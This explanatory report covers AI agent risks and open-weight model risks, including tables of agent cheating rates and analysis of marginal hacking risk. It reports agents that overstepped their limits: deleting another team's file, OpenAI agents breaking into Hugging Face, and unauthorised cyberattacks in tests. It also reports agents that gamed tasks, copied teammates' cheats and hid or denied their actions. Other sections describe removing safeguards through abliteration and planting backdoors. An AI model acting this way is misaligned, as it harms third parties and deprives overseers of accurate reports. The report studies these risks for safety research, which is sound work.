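Researchers can use a model's public checkpoints to study privacy. If the order of the training data is also public, a researcher can pick a phone number and find the point at which the model first saw it. Prompting successive checkpoints with the text around the number then shows when the model began to repeat it and whether it later stopped. Repeating this with thousands of numbers would help show which private details are most likely to leak. A much larger model may memorise more, so researchers would still need to check the results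 on a frontier model before applying them to it.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete with company labs at the frontier and concentrate on judging the quality of research, recording where knowledge comes from and checking whether others can reproduce it. A failed attempt to reproduce a company's result rarely leads to a product, but it can stop other researchers from wasting years on a false lead.

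Testing in less widely used languages is also cheap compared with training a model, and it depends mainly on people who know the language and the local forms of fraud. In the exercise that involved Kenya, the AI systems that graded models' answers were least reliable in Kiswahili, so a good safety score in Kiswahili was weaker evidence of safety than the same score in English. A company with few paying customers who speak a language has little commercial reason to correct such errors.

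Other neglected subjects need access to developers' records as well as a small grant. A hospital and a university could study how a chatbot's mistakes affect patients, but they would learn more with the developer's records of similar mistakes elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers samples of such records with privacy protections, and protecting companies from some legal liability in return. The research might cost little, but without that access even a well-funded team would see only the cases its own hospital had recorded.

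## What do people fear from AI agents, and do the fears match the record?

Developers who build AI agents worry mostly that the agents will make mistakes, leak data or damage the systems they work in. Agents cause such damage, but they have also knowingly gone against their users' wishes and hidden it, a risk developers seem to think about less. In one recent set of tests, agents from the best-funded labs cheated least, but one of those labs, OpenAI, was also responsible for one of the most serious agent incidents so far.

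### What developers worry about

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers building agents for customer support, information technology and other uses. In each hour-long interview, the developer described their team's recent discussions of risks, ranked five risks to their product and explained the order. They then picked one risk their team had tried to reduce and diagrammed its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

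| Worry | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, with errors building up over many steps | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of company secrets or personal data | 14 |
| Misuse of connected tools, or damage to connected systems | 10 |
| Breaking the rules set for the agent | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for what the agent does | 8 |
| Behaviour that developers cannot reproduce | 8 |

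Some of these worries came from experience. A security team flagged one developer's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer.

The developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. When they ranked risks, they mostly considered whether a failure would make the agent worse at its task, put users off, cause trouble after launch or break a regulation. One developer gave low priority to the risk that an agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". This is predictable, because product teams hear from customers when an agent gives wrong answers, and a clerk who loses a job to the agent is not a customer.

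Safeguards also cost money and can make an agent less useful. Of the 35 developers, 22 mentioned the engineering work involved and 12 said that safeguards could reduce performance. Developers usually made an agent safer by letting it do less, for example by limiting its tools, giving it easier problems or asking the user to approve each important step. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Responsibility was another obstacle, since 15 developers said that some risks came from parts another team had built or fell outside their job.

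All the developers worked for one large company that sells to other businesses, and all had already worked on reducing agent risks. Developers at a start-up with no ethics board or regulated clients may think about these risks even less.

### What the public notices

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 short scenarios, many based on reported incidents, and randomly assigned participants to them. In one, a user asks about a dog with diarrhoea, and Waso recommends putting the dog down and lists clinics that will do it.

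Participants knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as problems with how developers collect training data. Many thought users and the public should help deal with the risks, along with governments and companies.

The survey asked about chatbots, not agents. Waso can only recommend a clinic, which gives the owner time to doubt the advice, while an agent with access to the owner's calendar and bank account could book the appointment. If people mainly notice failures that appear in an answer, they may underestimate the risks of agents, which do much of their work out of sight. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder can see that it is tidy, but may not learn for weeks that the agent deleted a file they needed.

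Neither study can show how dangerous agents are. Inaccuracy came up in 19 of the IBM interviews and attackers gaining unauthorised use of an agent in three, but these counts don't measure how much harm each problem does. People tend to name problems they have experienced, and few have experienced a rare disaster. Judging the danger requires knowing what agents have done and how often.

### What agents have done

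METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). In 25 cases, the agent showed both.

Lee and colleagues identified ten kinds of risk in their interviews with developers, and deception was not among them. The developers did want to trace an agent's actions, mainly to fix errors and keep their clients' trust. Good records would also help expose an agent that hides something, but a developer who expects only honest mistakes might rely on the agent's own account of what it did. METR's list can't be used to estimate how common deception is, because METR collects only cases in which an agent acted deliberately.

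A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 complaints that users posted online.

| Harm reported | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: a loss the user could recover | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: costly to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
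| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The most common complaint, made in 43 percent of reports, was that an agent had been overeager. About 17 percent described destructive actions, which supports the IBM developers' fear of damage to connected systems. Unauthorised access appeared in 6.6 percent.

Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. They come largely from sites popular with programmers, so they are weak evidence about agents that book travel or answer customers. People are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, and they can't report failures that the agent hid from them. The collection shows that agents sometimes do serious damage and that most reported damage is small. It can't be used to estimate the risk per task, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

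### How often agents cheat in tests

Controlled tests can give a rate, because the tester knows how many times the agent tried. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking, or cheating, on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

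Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version of a scenario five times. A model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
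| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. These developers are companies, so their results are weak evidence about nonprofits. Two closed models cheated more than any open one, and one of the two came from Google, which has more chips than any other developer. The cheating rates of Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, more widely than those of the open-weight models, so knowing who made a model is not enough to predict how often it will cheat.

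Small differences in the ranking mean little. Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to 4 percentage points, so a model that behaved perfectly in 24 and always cheated in the 25th would score 4 percent. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The difference between 4 and 50 percent is far too large to come from a single scenario or the margin of error.

Gray Swan also has business ties to the companies it ranks. It sells private tests to developers and is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI ranked first. These ties are not evidence that anyone altered the results, and Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment. But it keeps the test items private to stop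 developers from training on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the tests.

A model that rarely cheats can still be unsafe in other ways. Faisal reports that the models ranked differently in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had one of the worst results, with an attack success rate of 94.3 percent over 15 attempts. For an agent that reads email from strangers, resistance to these attacks may matter more than the cheating score.

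The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. Its detection software may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher than reported.

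Cheating on a small task may also be a warning of worse behaviour. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If this holds for models in general, a developer that tolerates cheating because its model still scores well is taking a bigger risk than the scores show.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

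Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. One might plan a piece of software while others write its parts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. It compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people.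 Even with no needless treatments, the average cost would be $1,445 ((27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100).

The teams usually scored lower on safety than the single agent did. Each number in the table is the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points. The second task was to recommend news articles, the most popular of which tended to be false.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Avoiding false articles |
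|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap between teams and a single agent on sepsis and the smallest on news articles. Testing it only on news articles would suggest that its teams were nearly as safe as a single agent, but they were much less safe on the sepsis task.

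Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each programmer agent wrote its own part of the program, and often no agent ran the finished program on real data. An agent that noticed the program was missing sick patients was less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Some explained the harm away or left the problem to another agent.

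To check this explanation, the researchers recorded whether any agent in each run had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model, Opus 4.7.

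Some obvious remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review one another's work, telling reviewers to look for safety problems and giving the team a group chat. Two changes worked best: making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Together they brought teams close to the single agent on nearly every model. A small project could adopt both, since they require only different instructions and no new training.

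The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one. A hospital with a fixed budget might defend a program that treats fewer people. But many of the teams never checked how many patients the program missed, so they did not reach their choice by carefully weighing costs against lives.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated 70 percent of the time on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record.

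Review may be a weak safeguard partly because many of these agents seem to have learned about shortcuts by seeing them rejected, whereas a human team that sees a colleague's shortcut rejected usually learns not to try it. A developer could remove rejected work from the shared record before other agents read it, but this works only if the reviewer catches the shortcut first.

### Are well-funded labs the safe option?

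In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a cybersecurity test that did not permit it. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that investigators found none that alerted OpenAI.

The incident is strong evidence that wealth does not make a lab safe. OpenAI had more money for safeguards than any nonprofit, and its safeguards still failed. Its wealth also increased the danger, because it let OpenAI run tens of thousands of agents on the test, which a nonprofit on a small grant could not have afforded.

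Money did help after the attack. According to Basu, OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, and a team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days investigating. Their investigation covered only a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence. Faisal notes that the victim, Hugging Face, was first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July, and that OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July.

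Other large developers have had similar problems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) links to separate reports of unauthorised activity by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta during cybersecurity tests. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents using the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

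AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so customers would see less of it. Two months later, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, but the low score does not prove it because the two tests measure different behaviour.

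Large labs do tell outsiders more about how they test their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. It rated 13 at the highest levels of autonomy and found safety tests of the agent itself for only four of those: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23.

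These gaps do not show that the other agents are dangerous, since a developer can test an agent and keep the results private. But customers can't compare unpublished results. Publishing doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI was among the more open developers in the index, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face a few months later.

### OpenClaw and the risks of a volunteer project

OpenClaw is the best-known test of whether an agent from outside the large labs is more dangerous than one of theirs. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment in Vienna. It is an open-source harness, the software that lets a model act, so users can connect it to a model from another developer. People give it access to their email, calendars and messages, and programmers let it run commands on their machines.

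OpenClaw spread much faster than anyone could check it. Early in 2026, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running it and very few were auditing it. The maintainers had a backlog of 3,400 proposed changes to the code. Fort's company, AISLE, sells AI security tools and has an interest in finding flaws, but it also helped fix the 15 it found.

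Criminals have also used OpenClaw's skills, the add-ons that extend it, to spread malware. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that some skills contained malware, including two programs that steal information from Apple computers. Phone apps and browser extensions have long had the same problem, but it is worse for an agent because the user may already have given the agent access to the passwords and files a thief wants.

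In August, OpenClaw released version 2.0, which was easier to install. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, lists two weaknesses. OpenClaw stored passwords and other secrets without encryption. It also included a sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, but left it off by default. Easier installation attracts more people who don't understand the danger well enough to turn the sandbox on.

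The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 flaws, of which none were critical, 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The maintainers fixed every flaw that needed action.

Several of the flaws involved permissions that went wrong during a long task. Suppose a user lets an agent read a shared folder, then withdraws permission while the agent is still working. If the software checked permission only at the start, the agent can go on reading. Other long-running programs can have the same flaw. The remedy is to check permission again before each action.

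OpenClaw argues on its blog that its openness quickly made it safer, because the companies that use it now help to secure it. The audit supports this claim. Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, report a flaw and see whether the maintainers fix it, which is impossible with most closed agents. But the project's popularity probably mattered as much as its openness. An open-source agent with 50 users would be unlikely to get a free audit from a leading security company.

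OpenClaw, the most famous volunteer agent, is also less independent than its origins suggest. According to Fort, Steinberger joined OpenAI, and the project became a foundation that OpenAI continues to support. OpenClaw therefore depends partly on a frontier lab for money and security work.

OpenClaw's record suggests that small projects are more likely to have certain problems, such as unsafe default settings, unchecked add-ons and too few people to review the code. These problems can badly hurt the people who install the agent, though a cautious user can turn on the sandbox and refuse to install add-ons from strangers. The large labs have more people to deal with such problems, but they also run far more agents at once and give them harder tasks, so a failure can affect people who never chose to use the agent, as happened to Hugging Face with OpenAI's test.

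### An AI that predicts and does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers should avoid some of these problems by building a different kind of system. His nonprofit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists and later received its grant from the Alignment Project. The original $30 million would cover less than eight hours of OpenAI's research compute at the rate estimated earlier.

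*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an agent trained to achieve goals may deceive people, gain resources or avoid being switched off because doing so helps it succeed, whatever the goal is. The more capable the agent, the harder this is for people to notice. The paper therefore proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own in the world. One part would produce possible explanations of what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how likely each answer is to be true.

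Such a system could help researchers and also act as a check on agents. Before the agent in the earlier example deleted another team's file, the harness would have asked the Scientist AI how likely the deletion was to cause harm. If the probability was above a limit people had set, say 1 percent, the harness would have blocked the deletion and asked someone to decide. The Scientist AI gains nothing from the deletion, so it should have no reason to excuse it. An ordinary reviewer agent might instead go along with its teammates, as many of the agents in Vaid's experiments did.

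The 2025 paper offers a design and arguments for it, but no working system that matches a frontier model. A convincing test would run agents through scenarios such as Gray Swan's with and without the check, and count the cheats it stopped. It would also count the useful actions the check blocked by mistake, because a check that blocked every action would stop all cheating too.

One objection is that people will choose agents anyway. The IBM developers said limiting an agent makes it less valuable, and millions of people installed OpenClaw even though security experts had warned against it. A company that sold only predictions would lose customers to one whose product did the whole job. Even if every American lab agreed to stop building agents, foreign competitors would still have a strong reason to build them.

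Using the Scientist AI as a check partly answers this objection, since customers could keep their agents and add the check. But each check takes time and computing power, and six of the IBM developers complained that safeguards made their agents less cost-efficient. Companies would probably pay for these checks in banking or medicine, where one bad action can be very expensive. They would be less willing to do so for routine office work unless a law or an insurer required it.

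Even if a good predictor has no goals of its own, anyone can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal they choose, then having software carry out the answer. LawZero could refuse such questions if it ran the system on its own servers, but it could no longer control how people used the system if it published the weights, as many supporters of open AI would want.

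To work as a check, the Scientist AI must also be able to predict the effects of the agent's actions. A weak model may fail to predict the harm from a clever plan, so the Scientist AI might have to be nearly as capable as the agent it checks. LawZero would then need far more than its first $30 million, or help from a company that already has the compute.

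## What do people fear from open models, and what does the evidence show?

Critics of open-weight models mainly fear that criminals will use them for hacking and other attacks, because nobody can recall the weights or see who is running them. This fear became more realistic in late August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users because of its hacking ability. There is still little public evidence that open models have caused serious harm, and defenders use them too. Nearly all the models in dispute come from companies, so they give little reason to fear nonprofits.

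### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Suppose a criminal asks a closed model for help breaking into a bank. The developer can train the model to refuse, run separate software that looks for such requests, close the criminal's account and repair any safeguard that failed. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses most of these options. The model may still refuse, but users can undo this by fine-tuning it on examples in which it complies, or by abliteration, which removes the internal pattern associated with refusing.

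This is cheap. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives put it at a few thousand dollars in a November report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published.

| Fear | How the harm could happen | Does it apply to closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the weights | People keep sharing copies after the developer discovers a danger | Only if someone steals the weights |
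| Users can remove the safeguards | A little extra training undoes the refusals | Partly, because users can trick some closed models |
| Nobody monitors use | Criminals run the model on their own machines | Much less, because the developer can watch for misuse |
| A foreign developer may have hidden something | The model behaves normally until a certain input triggers harmful behaviour | Yes, and outsiders cannot examine the weights |
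| Free models drain money from research | Customers stop paying for a closed model soon after its release | Cheap closed models could have the same effect |

These differences make it hard to write one rule for both kinds of model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz notes that open-weight models can't have the kill switch that one proposal would require. He objects that they would get special treatment for being unsafe in this way.

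### How to calculate marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm it adds to what people could already do. For hacking, researchers can estimate this risk by comparing attackers who have the open model with attackers who have a closed model and attackers who have neither.

UK AISI built a simulated company network for such tests. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed model completed it in seven of ten, but with the developer's outer safeguards switched off. Suppose 5 percent of attempts got past those safeguards when they were on. The closed model would then succeed in 3.5 percent of attempts (0.7 × 0.05).

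| What an unskilled attacker has | Chance of success per attempt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 0% | Assumption |
| The best closed model, with safeguards | 3.5% | Test result and the assumed 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 10% | Test result |
| A future open model as good as the best closed one | 70% | Assumption |

Releasing Kimi K3 therefore adds 6.5 percentage points if the attacker already has access to the closed model. A future open model that succeeded 70 percent of the time would add 66.5 points. If the closed model's safeguards failed in 14 percent of attempts, releasing Kimi K3 would add nothing, because the two models would be equally useful to the attacker. Marginal risk can thus rise steeply as open models approach the frontier, especially if closed models have good safeguards.

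The attacker can also try again. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A closed model's developer might notice the first attempt and close the account.

The comparison also depends on which open models already exist. Once Kimi K3 is public, another open model with the same ability adds almost nothing. But seven releases that each add 10 percentage points would together raise the chance of success from zero to 70 percent, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this cumulative danger.

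These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attacker started with access to it. An expert could complete the attack without AI, so AI would mostly save them time.

### What tests of Chinese open models found

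Governments began publishing detailed tests of leading Chinese models in 2025 and tested several more in 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US agency CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran it on the agency's own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw without a stated malicious purpose. Security staff also build such attacks to test their own systems, so their requests are hard to distinguish from those of criminals.

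GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. It did better at resisting hijacking through instructions hidden in an agent's email or documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open models but less time than the closed American ones. CAISI left the model's safeguards in place for all these tests, so a criminal who removed them could get more help than these tests showed.

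Hacking ability improved quickly over the summer. The joint British and American test in July used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Models earn partial credit for progress toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

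GLM-5.3 reached that level weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify delaying publication of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

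Anthropic also tried simple ways of getting around the safeguards. They worked against GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never against the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers think open ones are dangerous, but others' tests point the same way:

- CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.
- The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
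- Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM-5.3 also shows why marginal risk depends on which existing models criminals can get. Mythos Preview already had these abilities in April, but Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 gave most criminals their first chance to use such a model freely, and by then defenders had had about five months to prepare.

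### Have criminals used open models?

There is good evidence that criminals have used open models in serious crimes, although it is hard to tell how much the models helped. The House chairmen describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial companies over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. To show that the open weights made the difference, investigators would need to know whether the attacker could have used a closed model or done the work by hand.

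GLM-5.3 has so far caused less visible damage than the tests might suggest. Donweb's blog reports that Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert considers this an argument against banning open models, and had already objected to alarm about them in an April essay in *Interconnects*, "Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering".

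A quiet first month is only modest evidence of safety. Victims may not discover a break-in for months, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used because nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3. The lack of monitoring also makes it hard to prove the critics right or wrong.

### Can a developer make weights safe to publish?

One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They searched the training data for terms linked to biological weapons, used a classifier to check the documents containing those terms, and removed the ones it flagged as dangerous. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full set.

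The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked them by training them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which often fail within a few dozen steps. Filtering is harder to undo because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, while a model that was only trained to refuse still contains it and will share it once the refusal is removed.

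The protection has a large gap because the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A person who gives the model a search tool and the right documents may get around the filter. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

In a later paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did about as badly as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute.

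Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Few users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Removing everything useful to hackers would leave a model poor at coding, which is one of the main uses of these models.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It may have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open models. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

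This tests marginal risk directly, and it is a better test than counting refusals because it assumes someone will remove the safeguards. But it needs staff and compute that a small nonprofit may not have. The result applied only to that model and the attack methods OpenAI knew at the time. Attackers may find better methods, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

### Chinese models in American companies

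Some critics worry more about who made a model than about its openness. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November 2026. The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

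The investigation found that some companies rely heavily on the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb also uses a Qwen model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so this use would not appear in sales figures.

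The chairmen's concern about customer data is their weakest for these companies. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. A hidden flaw is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to write secure code except when a prompt mentions a certain company, and testers who never tried that company's name would miss the flaw. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for other weaknesses, so its results don't show whether the model has a flaw like this.

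The evidence on dependence is mixed. DoorDash can keep running a model it has downloaded even if relations with China collapse, which it could not do with a closed Chinese service, but it could lose access to the next version. The chairmen report that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

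Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build its own open models. More American open models would do nothing to stop criminals, who can remove the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one.

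### Do free models drain the money for frontier research?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, made the best-known version of this argument. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he wrote on X that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" and that they "deter further AI capex" (spending on data centres and chips). Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, explains that Ball was talking about how fast the frontier advances. He accepts that open models spread AI to users about as quickly as closed ones do.

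The argument depends on timing. In June, Ball described a "narrow window" of a few months after release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model and earns $250 million a month above its running costs while the model leads. It needs four months to recover its money. If a free model of equal quality appears after three months and forces prices down to cost, the lab loses $250 million. Investors who expect that to happen will not fund the next model.

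Ball also predicted that governments would end up paying for frontier AI. In a passage quoted in BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*, he called one probable outcome "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as a public good. He considered this a dystopia, but people who support publicly funded models such as Apertus might welcome some version of it.

Critics attacked Ball's argument and his motives. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that using AI to solve problems is also progress, and that Ball measured only the speed of model development. The developer Krish Ray argued that giving capable AI to many people may be the best way to speed things up. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical dangers of a new taco brand. Ball accepted part of the short-term case for wide access but stood by his long-term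 argument about capital.

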